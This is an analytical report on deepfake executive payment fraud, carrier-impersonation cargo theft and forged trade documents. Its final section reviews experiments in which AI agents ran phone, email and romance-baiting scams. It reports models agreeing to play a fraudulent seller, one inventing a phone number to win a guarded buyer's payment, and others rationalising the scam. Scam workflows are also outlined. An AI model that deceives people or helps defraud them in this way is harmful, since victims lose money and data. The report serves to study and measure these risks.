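In July 2024, an executive at the carmaker Ferrari received WhatsApp messages that seemed to come from the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and concerned a large acquisition. The sender demanded discretion and said a lawyer would send a non-disclosure agreement. In the phone call that followed, the voice had Vigna's southern Italian accent, but the executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. He asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up.

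This account of the call comes from people who spoke to the news agency Bloomberg. The mechanical tone and the convincing accent both suggest a synthetic voice, but neither proves it, and a poor telephone connection can also make a person sound mechanical. The executive exposed the caller by asking a question the caller could not answer. A human mimic could not have answered it either, so the executive did not have to decide whether the voice was artificial.

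Earlier in 2024, fraudsters impersonated Mark Read, then the chief executive of the advertising group WPP. They used a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of him to arrange a video meeting with the head of one of the group's agencies. In the meeting, they imitated another senior executive with a voice clone and YouTube footage, and posed as Read in the written chat. They asked the agency head to set up a new business, in an attempt to obtain money and personal details. Read described the attempt in an email to colleagues, details of which the *Guardian* published, and said it had failed because staff were vigilant. The claim that AI was used comes from the company, which did not say exactly what had aroused suspicion.

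The Manhattan indictment also includes a failed attempt. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) describes how an employee of a New York investment firm received a message in October 2024 that seemed to come from the chief executive. The message asked for a signed non-disclosure agreement and referred the employee to a fake lawyer. The employee authorised a transfer of $2.85 million, but the firm's operations department stopped it at the last moment. Kapko lists a New York investment company, apparently the same firm, as having lost $2.8 million. If Edelson's account is correct, the firm did not lose the money, which would explain why it is missing from the six itemised losses.

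The fraud attempts at Ferrari and in New York failed for different reasons. At Ferrari, the target became suspicious and tested the caller. In New York, the deception worked, but the firm kept its money because someone outside the conversation had to handle the payment. The second kind of failure is more useful to a company assessing its own risk, because it does not depend on who answers the phone.

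The published record of such attempts is unrepresentative because companies choose whether to discuss them. A company looks good when it reports that an alert employee caught a fraud, whereas one that lost money has reason to keep quiet unless a police statement, court case or insurance claim reveals the loss. Attempts that the employee simply ignored seldom become news. Readers therefore can't tell from the named cases how often these frauds succeed.

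### The FBI's figures for 2025

Official totals avoid some of this selection because they include thousands of cases that never reach the press. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. It also recorded about $3.0 billion in losses from business email compromise that year and tied about $30 million of this to AI.

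So AI accounts for about 1% of the recorded losses from business email compromise. Only about 3% of the $893 million lost in complaints that mention AI came from business email compromise, so it would be a mistake to quote that figure as the cost of fake executives.

Spread evenly over the 20 months of the scheme alleged in the Manhattan indictment, $129 million comes to about $77 million a year, more than twice the FBI's $30 million total for all business email compromise tied to AI in 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, because some of the victims were outside the United States, the losses may have been concentrated in 2024, and not every company will have filed a complaint. But the five itemised American losses alone add up to about $20 million. If the allegations are accurate, either the complaints center never received many of these cases or the complaints did not mention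 AI.

Business email compromise was also a large problem before voice clones were common. The FBI's center linked 166,349 incidents and $26 billion to it between June 2016 and July 2019, IT Pro reported at the time. That total includes attempted as well as completed thefts, so it cannot be compared directly with the $3.0 billion for 2025. Still, it shows that criminals could redirect company payments on a huge scale with email and ordinary phone calls before they added AI.

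In Britain, too, fake executives account for a small share of losses from payment fraud. Heaton (2026), in *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer*, a post on a technology consultancy's website, cites data from the trade association UK Finance for the first half of 2026. Losses from frauds in which victims were tricked into sending money themselves rose by 22% to £316 million. Fraud in a chief executive's name made up about 1% of that total. Its losses more than doubled, to £3.3 million, and it had the highest average loss of any type. Frauds that redirected invoices or regular payments cost £18.7 million, more than five times as much as fraud in a chief executive's name.

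These categories record who the fraudster claimed to be and don't count AI use separately, so they don't show that better voice clones caused the doubling. The total is also small enough for a few cases to change it greatly. The British company in the Manhattan indictment allegedly lost $11.6 million, well over twice what UK Finance recorded for all chief-executive fraud in those six months.

### Why the counts may be too low or too high

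Victims can mention AI in a complaint only if they suspect it, and a good voice clone gives them little reason to. Someone deceived by one will report a call from a person impersonating the chief executive, or may even say that the real executive's account was hacked. AI-written text is even harder to notice. An email may show no sign that a language model wrote it, corrected its grammar or translated it, and investigators may find out only if they seize the fraudster's computer.

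Companies may also choose not to report a loss because they are embarrassed or fear how customers or shareholders will react. If they do report it, the employee who fills in the complaint may know where the money went but little about how the call was produced. The FBI's figure therefore includes a fraud only if the victim discovers it, files a complaint, suspects AI and mentions it.

Complaints can also mention AI when the fraudster didn't use it, which inflates the total unless the FBI checks each case. A victim who has read about deepfakes may assume that a convincing caller was one, and an employee who has sent millions to a stranger may find the mistake easier to explain by blaming advanced technology. A complaint can also mention AI for an unrelated reason, such as when a fraudulent investment was advertised as an AI trading system.

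Press accounts are especially likely to overstate AI's role, since AI is often what makes an ordinary fraud newsworthy. Straight Arrow's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* describes a woman who lost $1,200, then acknowledges that it isn't clear whether the fraudsters used AI. Readers who remember the headline and the victim will probably count it as an AI scam anyway. The same error happened more slowly in the 2019 case, as successive articles came to report an insurer's belief as established fact. Security companies add to the problem when they repeat such stories to sell protection against deepfakes.

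There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out, because they affect the two figures differently. Undercounting is probably the larger problem in the $30 million for business email compromise, since a victim fooled by a competent imitation won't know to report AI, and a single indictment suggests much larger losses. In the $893 million for all complaints that mention AI, loose use of the term could matter as much as undercounting. Neither figure supports a precise estimate of how much money criminals gained by using AI. The year-to-year trend will also be hard to interpret, because people will mention AI more often as they hear more about it.

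A more reliable count would need a sample of cases that investigators had examined in detail, with recordings or seized devices where possible. The investigators would also have to decide which uses of AI to count. A fraudster who clones a voice for a call has clearly used AI to deceive the victim, but one who asks a language model to correct the spelling in an invoice might have succeeded without it.

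### Secrecy, urgency and a second authority

The evidence that the fraudsters used AI varies, but the stories they told are very similar. The table compares these stories, including the one used in the failed attempt at Ferrari.

| Case | Whom the fraudsters imitated or invented | Reason for secrecy or haste | Who could send or authorise the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| British energy firm, 2019 | Parent company's chief executive | Payment due within an hour | The firm's own chief executive |
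| Hong Kong branch, 2020 | Company director and a lawyer | A planned acquisition | The branch manager |
| Arup, 2024 | Chief financial officer and other colleagues | A secret transaction | One employee, in 15 transfers |
| Ferrari, 2024 (failed) | Chief executive, with a lawyer to follow | A confidential acquisition | No payment made |
| Singapore, 2025 | Senior executives and a lawyer | A restructuring, with a non-disclosure agreement | The finance director |
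| Alleged scheme, 2024–2026 | Chief executives and lawyers | A confidential deal, with a non-disclosure agreement | Staff with authority over large transfers |

A confidential deal is a useful pretext because it explains why a senior executive would contact someone in accounting directly, use a private messaging service and request a large payment to a payee that the company has never dealt with. Most importantly, it makes silence seem like part of the job. An employee who would normally mention a $5 million transfer to a colleague has a signed agreement that seems to forbid it. The "Lawyer Call" script suggests that the group had prepared what to say to keep the employee from talking.

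Urgency is less consistent. The caller in 2019 set a one-hour deadline, and the Ferrari messages pressed for a quick signature. But the alleged $129 million scheme involved an email, an agreement, a call from the executive and at least one conversation with a lawyer, and public accounts stress confidentiality much more than speed. The Arup employee made 15 separate transfers. A warning to staff that focuses on hurried requests would therefore miss some of the most expensive frauds, in which the fraudsters took time to make the deal seem real.

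Heaton argues that the false lawyer matters more than the deepfake, because the lawyer makes the request look professionally checked and gives the employee a reason to bypass the company's normal approval. The first point fits the other cases well. An employee who doubts the chief executive's call can ask the lawyer, who will confirm it. In the Arup meeting, the familiar colleagues around the chief financial officer served a similar purpose. To the employee, two or more people seem to agree independently, although the same group controls all of them.

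His comparison between the lawyer and the deepfake is harder to support. The energy firm paid without any lawyer, and the Arup employee, who had distrusted a written message, changed her mind after the video meeting. No case shows what would have happened if the fraudsters had used only the lawyer or only the imitated executive. It seems likely that the executive's voice gets the employee to take the request seriously and the lawyer then gets the payment made. Getting the payment made can take longer and involve more questions, which may be why the group allegedly gave that task to a man with a script.

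These features also appear in attempts that failed, so they cannot by themselves explain why some companies lost money. The closest available comparison is the New York investment firm, which the same group allegedly approached with the same story about a deal, an agreement and a lawyer. Its employee believed the story and authorised the payment, as employees elsewhere did, but the operations department could still stop the transfer. At Arup, one deceived employee was able to complete 15 transfers, and nobody else at the company stopped her before the money had gone.

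## False shipping instructions and stolen cargo

In strategic cargo theft, thieves obtain a shipment by deception, for example by posing as the haulier due to collect it. In a September 2025 notice, the U.S. Department of Transportation distinguished this from straight theft, in which thieves steal a trailer, a parked truck or part of a container's contents.

### How companies book and release a load

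In American road freight, the shipper is the company with goods to send, and the carrier is the trucking company that transports them. A broker often finds the carrier for a fee. Shippers and brokers advertise shipments on load boards, online marketplaces where carriers look for work. The bill of lading records what goods the carrier has received and where they are to go.

In *Affidavit in Support of a Criminal Complaint*, the FBI agent Relatic (2026) describes how freight is usually booked and collected. A shipper advertises a load, carriers bid for it, and the shipper chooses one based on price and reputation. The shipper then gives the carrier information, such as a pickup number, to show the warehouse that the carrier is authorized to collect the goods. Warehouse staff release the load when the driver presents the number.

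The companies involved in a shipment may know each other only by email and telephone. In one theft that Relatic investigated, the shipper was in Maine, the goods were in another company's warehouse in Massachusetts, and the carrier was in Illinois. Shippers judge an unfamiliar carrier partly by its registration with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, which issues each carrier a number and keeps its contact details. A thief who takes over an established carrier's identity therefore also gains its reputation.

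### From a hacked account to a diverted truck

On 30 April 2026, the FBI warned of a cargo theft scheme that thieves have used since at least 2024. According to the FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026), the scheme often begins when a carrier receives an email that seems to come from a broker. A link in the email, supposedly to a contract or a bad review, installs software that lets the thieves control the recipient's computer remotely.

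The thieves then use the stolen account to advertise loads that don't exist, sometimes tens of thousands of them. When another carrier bids on one, the thieves send it a contract that gives them access to its computers too.

Next, the thieves bid for real loads in the name of a carrier whose accounts they control. They change its contact details in the federal register, so a broker who looks up the carrier may call the thieves instead. They also update its insurance information to qualify for loads that the real carrier did not previously accept.

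After winning a load, the thieves pass the job on to another driver, a practice called double brokering, and provide a bill of lading altered to show a new destination. The FBI describes these drivers as "partially unwitting". A driver who thinks the job is ordinary has little reason to question the address. The goods then move to other trucks, whose drivers are part of the scheme. The thieves resell the goods or, in some cases, demand a ransom from the broker to reveal where they are. The real carrier may know nothing until brokers call about missing loads.

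False shipping instructions let thieves steal cargo without breaking into a warehouse or hijacking a truck. With a booking and a pickup number, they can persuade warehouse staff to hand over the goods. If the goods are already on the road, thieves can change the delivery address so that the driver brings them the load. As in the payment frauds, the people who give up the property think they are doing their normal jobs.

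### Three prosecutions

Authorities arrested Romoy Forbes, a New York man, on 5 February 2026. Prosecutors accuse him of conspiring to break into carriers' email accounts, book loads in the carriers' names and sell the goods (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, *New York Man Charged in Multi-State Organized Cargo-Theft Conspiracy*). The office's later announcement, *New York Man Charged in Multi-State Cargo-Theft Conspiracy*, puts the value of the stolen beer, snow crab, blueberries and cologne at more than $800,000. No court has convicted Forbes, and the details below are allegations.

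The crab, worth about $325,000, was in the Massachusetts warehouse. On 14 July 2025, someone called the shipper, claimed to work for the Illinois carrier and gave the carrier's real email address. The shipper sent its forms to that address, and a conspirator who had hacked the account returned them completed.

Forbes allegedly arrived the next morning in a red truck without the carrier's logo. Before releasing the pickup number, the shipper's representative asked for a photograph of the truck and a phone number for tracking the driver. The conspirator emailed pictures of a grey truck with the carrier's name on it and a different phone number from the one Forbes had given the warehouse. The tracking service still showed the driver at the warehouse, and the shipper sent the pickup number without anyone comparing the pictures with the truck outside.

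Relatic found text messages on Forbes's phone from a contact named "Josh", who had sent him the pictures, the pickup number and the carrier name to give if anyone asked. By that evening, the crab was at a loading dock in Queens, New York. The shipper's representative discovered the fraud on 16 July, after the tracking stopped and a call to the carrier's main number reached its real staff. An email to the carrier would have gone to the thieves, even though the address was genuine.

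In June 2026, Manhattan's district attorney announced charges against eight people accused of posing as carriers to steal nearly $5 million in goods. This state case is separate from the federal indictment over fake chief executives. Insurance Journal (2026) lists the goods taken in six alleged thefts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Virginia between October 2025 and April 2026: $165,000 of lamb, $295,000 of beef, $432,000 of cheese, more than $266,000 of copper and more than $3.3 million of cigarettes. The group allegedly took the goods to New York City to sell on the black market.

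These amounts add up to about $4.46 million, close to the $4.49 million that FreightWaves' *Eight indicted in alleged carrier impersonation scheme* reports from the indictment. Cigarettes make up about three quarters of the total. Prosecutors also allege unauthorised use of shipment information, which suggests that the thieves chose valuable loads rather than finding them by luck. Such information can come from an insider or a hacked account. Risk & Insurance's *Strategic Cargo Theft Now Accounts for Nearly a Third of All US* (2026), which summarises a study by BSI Consulting and the insurer Munich Re Specialty, reports that insiders take part in about 22% of recorded cargo thefts worldwide.

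Federal prosecutors in New York charged eight other people the same month over thefts of at least $10 million in goods since March 2023. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Eight Charged In International Cargo Theft Conspiracy*), a dispatcher abroad worked with drivers, facilitators and labourers in the United States. Some members allegedly impersonated carriers to win contracts, while others changed delivery addresses on shipping papers and removed tracking devices from the cargo. The methods described in that announcement and in Relatic's account of the crab theft, such as hacked accounts, telephone calls and altered papers, do not require AI.

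### Fewer thefts, larger losses

The FBI puts cargo theft losses in the United States and Canada at nearly $725 million for 2025, up 60% from 2024. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that confirmed thefts rose only 18%, from 2,243 to 2,646, so the average value per theft also rose, to $273,990.

In 2026, the number of incidents fell but losses kept rising. The figures in Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) come from CargoNet, a theft-tracking service run by the data company Verisk.

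| United States and Canada | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 2,755 | 2,072 | −25% |
| Estimated losses | about $517 million | $718.9 million | +39% |
| Average value, where documented | $261,115 | $448,456 | +72% |

A few very large thefts helped raise the average. Between July and September 2026, CargoNet recorded 19 thefts of at least $1 million each, compared with nine a year earlier. Many involved expensive electronics or materials for data centres. The incident counts include supply chain crimes other than confirmed cargo theft, so the 2,755 incidents in nine months of 2025 exceed the 2,646 confirmed thefts in the whole year.

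Deception makes up a growing share of these incidents, though the number of deceptions may not be rising. According to FleetOwner's *Verisk CargoNet reports higher cargo theft losses despite fewer incidents* (2026), fictitious pickups, in which thieves trick someone into releasing a load, rose from 18% of incidents in the third quarter of 2025 to 25% a year later. Total incidents fell by 33% over the same period, to 547, which implies that fictitious pickups fell from roughly 147 to 137 and that their share grew because other incidents fell faster.

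By contrast, Food Logistics' *U.S. Cargo Theft Dipped in Q1 While Deceptive Pickup Schemes Jumped 31%* reports that deceptive pickups increased in the first quarter of 2026 while thefts overall declined, based on figures from Overhaul, a company that sells cargo security. The figures may differ because they cover different quarters and come from different collections of reports.

Most cargo theft still involves no elaborate deception. The Department of Transportation found that straight theft accounts for more than two thirds of cases, according to Commercial Carrier Journal's *U.S. Cargo Theft Losses Hit $725M Amid AI Scams, DOT Report Warns* (2026). BSI and Munich Re put strategic theft at about 30% of reported US incidents in 2025. Pilferage, or taking small quantities from trailers, was the most common method in Overhaul's data for that year, at 43%, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Cargo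 Thefts Continue to Climb in U.S. as Fraud Tactics Evolve*. These counts don't support the claim in SecurityWeek's *NMFTA Warns of Surge and Sophistication of Cyber-Enabled Cargo Theft* that cyber-enabled theft is rapidly replacing the traditional kind. Deception could still account for a larger share of the money lost, since the two-thirds figure counts cases, not their value.

Even official averages differ widely. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trend Analysis and Strategies to Counter Cargo Theft in the United States* (2026) gives the same $725 million total as the FBI but an average declared value of $107,222 per stolen load. At that average, 2,646 thefts would total only about $284 million. The two averages must therefore be based on different sets of thefts or different ways of valuing the goods.

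Unreported thefts add much more uncertainty. Commercial Carrier Journal cites experts who think real losses may be 10 to 15 times the recorded amount, or roughly $7 billion to $11 billion for 2025. Risk & Insurance quotes industry estimates of $3.5 billion to $10 billion a year for strategic theft alone. Nobody can verify these estimates, because they include thefts that companies never report. According to the Federal Maritime Commission's *2024 Bentzel Cargo Theft Report* (2024), the gap between real and recorded losses could be large because companies fear bad publicity and higher insurance premiums, settle losses privately, or have deductibles too high to make a claim worthwhile. Companies also often report late, so recent counts may rise.

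### The evidence that thieves use AI

US agencies differ in how much they emphasise AI's role in cargo theft. In its November 2026 report to Congress, the Department of Transportation lists AI tools among the methods of organised cargo thieves, alongside identity theft, automated phishing and double brokering. Seven months earlier, the FBI described the whole scheme in detail without mentioning AI. The department's published findings include no figure for the share of thefts or losses that involve AI.

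People in the freight industry describe AI use more specifically, but much of what they say is second-hand. In FreightWaves' *AI deepfakes fueling digitally-enabled crime wave in the freight industry*, Danny Ramon of Overhaul says that organised groups increasingly use AI-generated voices and invented identities to pass verification calls. Danielle Spinelli of the logistics software company Descartes says she has "heard of" brokers getting calls from AI bots that pose as carriers. Neither gives a count or identifies a theft that involved these methods, and both work for companies that sell products to the industry.

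Total Quality Logistics, a large freight broker, provides more direct evidence. Its director of risk, David Mitsui, reports in Transport Topics' *Trucking Firms Face AI-Enabled Fraud Schemes* an increase in falsified shipment documents, altered insurance certificates, manipulated driving licences and edited pictures of equipment and cargo. AI makes such forgeries easier, but ordinary image-editing software can produce them too, so an increase in forged documents is not a measure of AI use.

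Even a database devoted to AI incidents adds little. It includes Jalopnik's *Cargo Freight Thieves Are Embracing AI To Target An Already-Struggling Supply Chain* (2026), which attributes phishing and false documents to AI in general terms. The article mentions only one theft, of Nike shoes, as an example of losses rather than of AI use.

Cargo thieves, like the fake lawyers in the payment frauds, have little need of voice clones, because a broker seldom knows the real dispatcher's voice. AI would be more useful for contacting many companies at once, in fluent English and with the right trade terms. This fits Spinelli's account that callers use bots to avoid an accent that might arouse suspicion. Some thieves probably do work this way, since the tools are cheap and many people in the industry report it. But the available evidence can't show whether AI contributes to a few percent of deceptive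 thefts or to most of them.

### Forged documents and letters of credit

Fraudsters can also use shipping papers to steal money without delivering any goods. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay a seller who presents specified documents, typically including an invoice and a bill of lading. Companies in different countries use it so that the seller has assurance of payment before shipping the goods and the buyer doesn't have to pay until they are shipped.

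Under UCP 600, the international rules for letters of credit, the bank checks the documents and doesn't inspect the cargo (Hoffman, 2025, *AI-generated fraud*). A dishonest seller could therefore ship nothing, present forged papers and collect the payment. If the papers appear to be in order, the buyer usually has to reimburse the bank and bears the loss.

Hoffman describes a hypothetical scheme in which AI produces a complete set of papers for a shipment that does not exist, including packing lists, quality certificates and tracking data. A language model could help a forger make the weights, dates and descriptions agree across these documents more quickly. It could not make the shipping company's own records match a false bill of lading, but trade information is scattered among banks, shippers, insurers and buyers, and Hoffman points out that none of them has all of it.

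In a survey reported by Hoffman, only 4% of trade finance professionals thought banks were very prepared for AI-driven fraud, and 38% thought they were not prepared. Almost half expected AI to increase financial crime in trade finance, while 22% did not. The survey measures what professionals expect, not how often such fraud happens. The only specific fraud Hoffman recounts is the Arup video meeting, which did not involve a letter of credit. Forged trade documents are an old problem, but the fully AI-generated shipment is so far only hypothetical.

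### Trucks, warehouses and buyers

Stolen money can move between bank accounts, but stolen cargo has to be physically handled. Snow crab, for example, needs a refrigerated truck, a place to unload and a buyer who won't ask much about where it came from. Even the group with a dispatcher abroad allegedly needed drivers and workers in the United States, as well as "fences" who bought and resold stolen goods.

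Posing convincingly as a legitimate carrier can also be expensive. According to Ramon's *Deceptive pickups drive new wave of cargo crime* in Commercial Carrier Journal, some groups spend more than $10,000 to cover a truck in another company's markings, and others spend about the same to buy an established carrier, including its phone numbers and load board accounts. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) describes such purchases as frequent and largely unregulated. Verisk argues that anti-fraud tools work and are forcing criminals into more elaborate schemes. It has an interest in this conclusion because its business includes theft prevention, but the sums Ramon describes are consistent with it.

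Stolen goods are harder to turn into profit than a bank transfer. Forbes allegedly agreed to sell a load of blueberries he had collected for $4,000 to a contact saved in his phone as "my customer for everything", who said he didn't really sell produce. Ramon says thieves now choose goods by how quickly they can sell them, often through social media and online shops, where they can keep the whole sale price. Thieves are also limited by how much a truck can carry. The average recorded theft in 2025 was worth about $274,000, whereas each company itemised in the chief-executive indictment allegedly lost millions.

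An AI agent could in principle find a load, write the emails, make the calls and hire a driver. The driver need not know about the theft, so the transport doesn't always require an accomplice. Unloading, storage and resale are harder to automate. A ransom demand removes the need for a buyer, but the thieves still have to hide the goods while they negotiate.

Each physical step also gives someone a chance to notice the theft. Warehouse staff can check the driver, a broker can see that a truck has left its route, and police can look for the goods where thieves unload or sell them. The people who do the physical work also leave evidence. Forbes allegedly showed the warehouse his own identity card and gave it his own phone number, while cameras filmed him. The person who controlled the carrier's email account was much less exposed.

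These chances don't last long. The crab left Massachusetts in the morning and reached Queens by evening, and the shipper didn't learn of the theft until the next day. A bank can sometimes freeze stolen money days later, as in the Singapore case, but the crab can't be recovered once a grocer's customers have bought it.

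## AI systems that run the scam themselves: experiments, criminal use and costs

In the frauds described so far, people seem to have done most of the talking. The man accused of playing the British lawyers had a handwritten script, and a conspirator answered the shipper's emails in the crab theft. Since 2024, researchers have tested whether an AI system can hold such conversations by itself, and how much that costs. The cost matters because the work of talking to victims has long limited which frauds are worth attempting.

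### Automated telephone scams

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) connected a model that could listen and speak to a web browser. They gave it instructions for five common scams, such as posing as a bank to get into a customer's account, and ran each scam five times on real websites while playing a gullible victim. The agent succeeded in nine of the 25 runs (36%). In the hardest scam, it had to obtain a user name, a password and a security code, log in to the bank and make a transfer. This took 26 actions and about three minutes, and the agent succeeded in one of five attempts.

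Many failures came from misheard passwords and user names, and others from the bank's complicated website. Because the victim believed everything, the experiment tested whether the agent could carry out the practical steps of a scam, not whether it could persuade anyone. Fang and colleagues put the average cost of a successful scam below $0.75, but they counted only the runs that succeeded. The one successful bank transfer cost $2.51. If each of the four failed attempts cost as much, the transfer really cost more than $12.

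*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of how well software could persuade people through "vishing", or phishing by voice. Each of 240 paid volunteers played a secretary at an invented company and took three calls from an automated caller, without knowing that it was software. Two calls were harmless. In the other, the caller posed as a business partner, an IT specialist or a personnel officer and asked for the chief executive's direct number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all of which were fictitious.

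Altogether, 124 volunteers (52%) disclosed the information, but the share depended heavily on their instructions. Of the 60 who were told only to act professionally, 46 (77%) disclosed it. Another 60 were told that the company had already received such calls and that staff were responsible for protecting its information, and 20 of them (33%) disclosed it. Of the 116 volunteers across all groups who did not, 48 put the caller off, for example by suggesting a colleague or an email to the company's general address.

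Asked afterwards, 82% of the volunteers said they had recognised the caller as AI at once or after a few exchanges. Hindsight may have inflated this figure, because the researchers had just told them the caller was AI. If the figure is right, at least 81 of the 124 people who disclosed the information had realised at some point that they were talking to a machine. An artificial voice evidently doesn't make everyone suspicious, perhaps because legitimate companies use automated callers too.

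Longer calls succeeded less often. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice the deception. But the software was supposed to end a call once it had the information, which would make successful calls shorter in any case.

Each scam call cost about $0.39, most of it for the synthetic voice. Including the cost of failed calls, each disclosure cost from $0.50 among volunteers who received no warning to $1.16 among those who received the strongest warning. No human callers took part, so the experiment can't show whether a person would have done better. Both telephone studies used models that developers have long since replaced. In a quarter of the calls to the volunteers, the software took more than 2.1 seconds on average to reply, a delay that newer speech systems can shorten.

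### Targeted emails

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared AI with human writers of spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to a particular person or group. The 101 participants, recruited mainly through universities, expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups. For two of the groups, an AI tool searched the web for information about each person, wrote a profile and used it to write an email.

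| Email | Recipients who clicked the link |
|---|---|
| Existing spam, adapted to pass spam filters | 12% |
| Written by human experts | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI | 54% |
| Researched and written by AI, with human corrections | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so the tie between the AI and the experts is imprecise, and the true rates could differ by some 30 percentage points in either direction. The advantage of both over the adapted spam is much harder to attribute to chance. The experts wrote a single email about research jobs for their whole group, while the AI wrote to each person individually. Its research was accurate and useful for 88% of the people and concerned the wrong person for 4%. When the researchers did the same work by hand for four people, it took them about 34 minutes per person, while the AI did it for about four cents.

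A year later, Heiding and Lermen sent AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from two organisations for older people in California (*Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, 2025). Each volunteer received one to three emails, and 12 (11%) clicked a link. The researchers call these 12 "compromised", but the link led only to a page that explained the study. One of them, an 85-year-old retired physician, said he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

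The 11% is far below the 54% of the earlier study, but this does not show that older people are harder to deceive. The example email that Heiding and Lermen publish offers free coffee at a charity event and mentions nothing specific about the recipient except a name. The volunteers also knew they were taking part in a study about emails, and some received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. Nobody in this study received emails written by people, so it can't show how much difference AI made.

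AI can also build the website that such an email links to. Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*, had 40 AI coding agents copy a real website from a picture. More than a third produced no working page, but some succeeded every time. None of the agents in the published results took more than about 15 minutes or had a listed cost above $2.

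### A week of friendly messages

Some of the most damaging scams take much longer than a call or an email. In romance baiting, a scammer befriends or courts someone by text message over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, simulated the middle stage of such a scam, when the scammer builds trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were both human. One was a person from the researchers' university with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent. Both followed a plan based on real scammers' manuals but kept the conversation platonic.

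Besides a language model, the agent needed software that kept summaries of earlier days, gave its replies a more human style and timing, and restarted the conversation after a long silence. Some volunteers briefly doubted that their partner was human, but nearly all of them dismissed the doubt. When the agent forgot a name, apologizing for being forgetful was enough to allay suspicion.

On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent persuaded ten volunteers (46%), and the human partners persuaded four (18%). The volunteers also reported trusting the agent more and sent it between 70% and 80% of their messages.

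This is the most direct comparison of AI and people in a long deception, but it has several weaknesses besides its size. The human partners recommended a puzzle app and the agent a productivity app, each with a different pretext, so the apps may account for some of the gap. Ten of the 32 people who joined the main study left before the end, though the researchers say their reasons had nothing to do with the study. The human partners were also beginners, who had neither a professional scammer's months of practice nor the threat of punishment if they failed. The experiment shows that an AI agent can win a stranger's trust over a week, but not whether an agent would outdo an experienced criminal.

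Gressel and colleagues also tested whether three widely available automatic filters would detect such conversations. They generated 250 simulated romance-baiting dialogues, which stopped before any request for money. None of the filters correctly identified a single one, although one filter flagged 97.6% of simulated tax scams and 75.6% of simulated shopping scams. The few alarms raised by the romance-baiting dialogues were mistakes, such as when one filter classified a friendly joke as harassment. The missed detections are unsurprising because the messages are harmless until someone mentions an investment.

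### Which models will play a scammer

By 2026, researchers had less reason to doubt that models could hold scam conversations. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) tested whether ordinary commercial models would agree to hold them. It used a common scam on second-hand marketplaces, in which a seller offers free furniture, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Ten models played the seller, and each also played four kinds of buyer, from trusting to guarded. In 737 of the 1,200 conversations (61%), the buyer paid all or part of the fee in advance, typically by the third turn.

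In conversations where the model accepted the seller's role, the guarded buyer paid only 21% of the time, while the other three kinds of buyer paid between 87% and 92% of the time. The guarded buyer wanted evidence of a traceable person, such as a full name or phone number. The most willing model invented such details, including a phone number in 16 conversations with the guarded buyer, who paid in all 16.

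Some models protected the buyer. xAI's Grok refused all 120 times. Meta's Muse often broke off to warn the buyer. Anthropic's Claude Opus seldom refused, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it agreed that the buyer need not pay until the furniture arrived. It would score almost as badly as models that took the money on a test that counted only refusals. Squire therefore recommends scoring such tests by what happens to the victim's money.

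In 472 conversations, the seller model's reasoning or messages treated the situation as a possible scam. The buyer kept the money in 339 of these and paid in advance in the other 133. In one of those 133, the model reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because "I do intend to deliver". Squire treats such statements as invented excuses. But the instructions never said that the furniture didn't exist or that no delivery would follow, and an honest seller who wanted payment in advance could have used much the same wording. The results therefore mix willingness to defraud with willingness to follow a suspicious instruction, either of which would benefit a criminal.

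The payment rates are also weak evidence of how human buyers would behave. The instructions told each simulated buyer to want the furniture and specified what would persuade it to pay. Since the same model played both sides, a high rate could mean that the model was good at selling or that it was easy to persuade as a buyer.

In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model could protect someone while a deception was under way. They generated 300 conversations about renting a home, 240 of them scams, and showed them to five models a few messages at a time. At each stage, the model had to choose whether to let the renter continue, ask them to verify something, warn them or tell them to stop. None of the models explicitly endorsed a harmful request, but the share of scams in which they intervened at all ranged from 0% to 96.3%.

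The models sometimes warned for the wrong reason, such as doubting who the contact was when the problem was an unauthorised payment route. A renter who then confirmed the contact's identity might feel safe to pay. The test was also easier than a real conversation in one respect, because the scammer's messages were fixed in advance. A live scammer, human or AI, could respond to a warning with a new explanation.

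### Clicks, role-play and simulated victims

None of the experiments that put an AI scammer in contact with people or simulated victims measured whether someone would lose their own money.

| Study | Who was on the other side | What counted as success | Comparison with human scammers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Researchers playing a gullible victim | Completing the scam on a real website | None |
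| Figueiredo and colleagues | Paid volunteers playing a secretary | Disclosure of fictitious information | None |
| Heiding and colleagues | Volunteers expecting marketing emails | A click | Emails by human experts |
| Heiding and Lermen | Older volunteers in an email study | A click | None |
| Gressel and colleagues | Volunteers who had agreed to chat daily | Installing a harmless app | Newly trained partners |
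| Squire | The same AI model playing a buyer | A simulated payment | None |

There are good ethical reasons for these choices. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails based on public social media posts, explains that sending the emails to the people they targeted would have raised substantial ethical concerns. It instead asked one group of people to rate how suspicious AI-written emails looked and another group to rate real phishing emails. Such ratings are safe to collect, but someone who judges an email in a survey may behave differently when the same email arrives in a full inbox.

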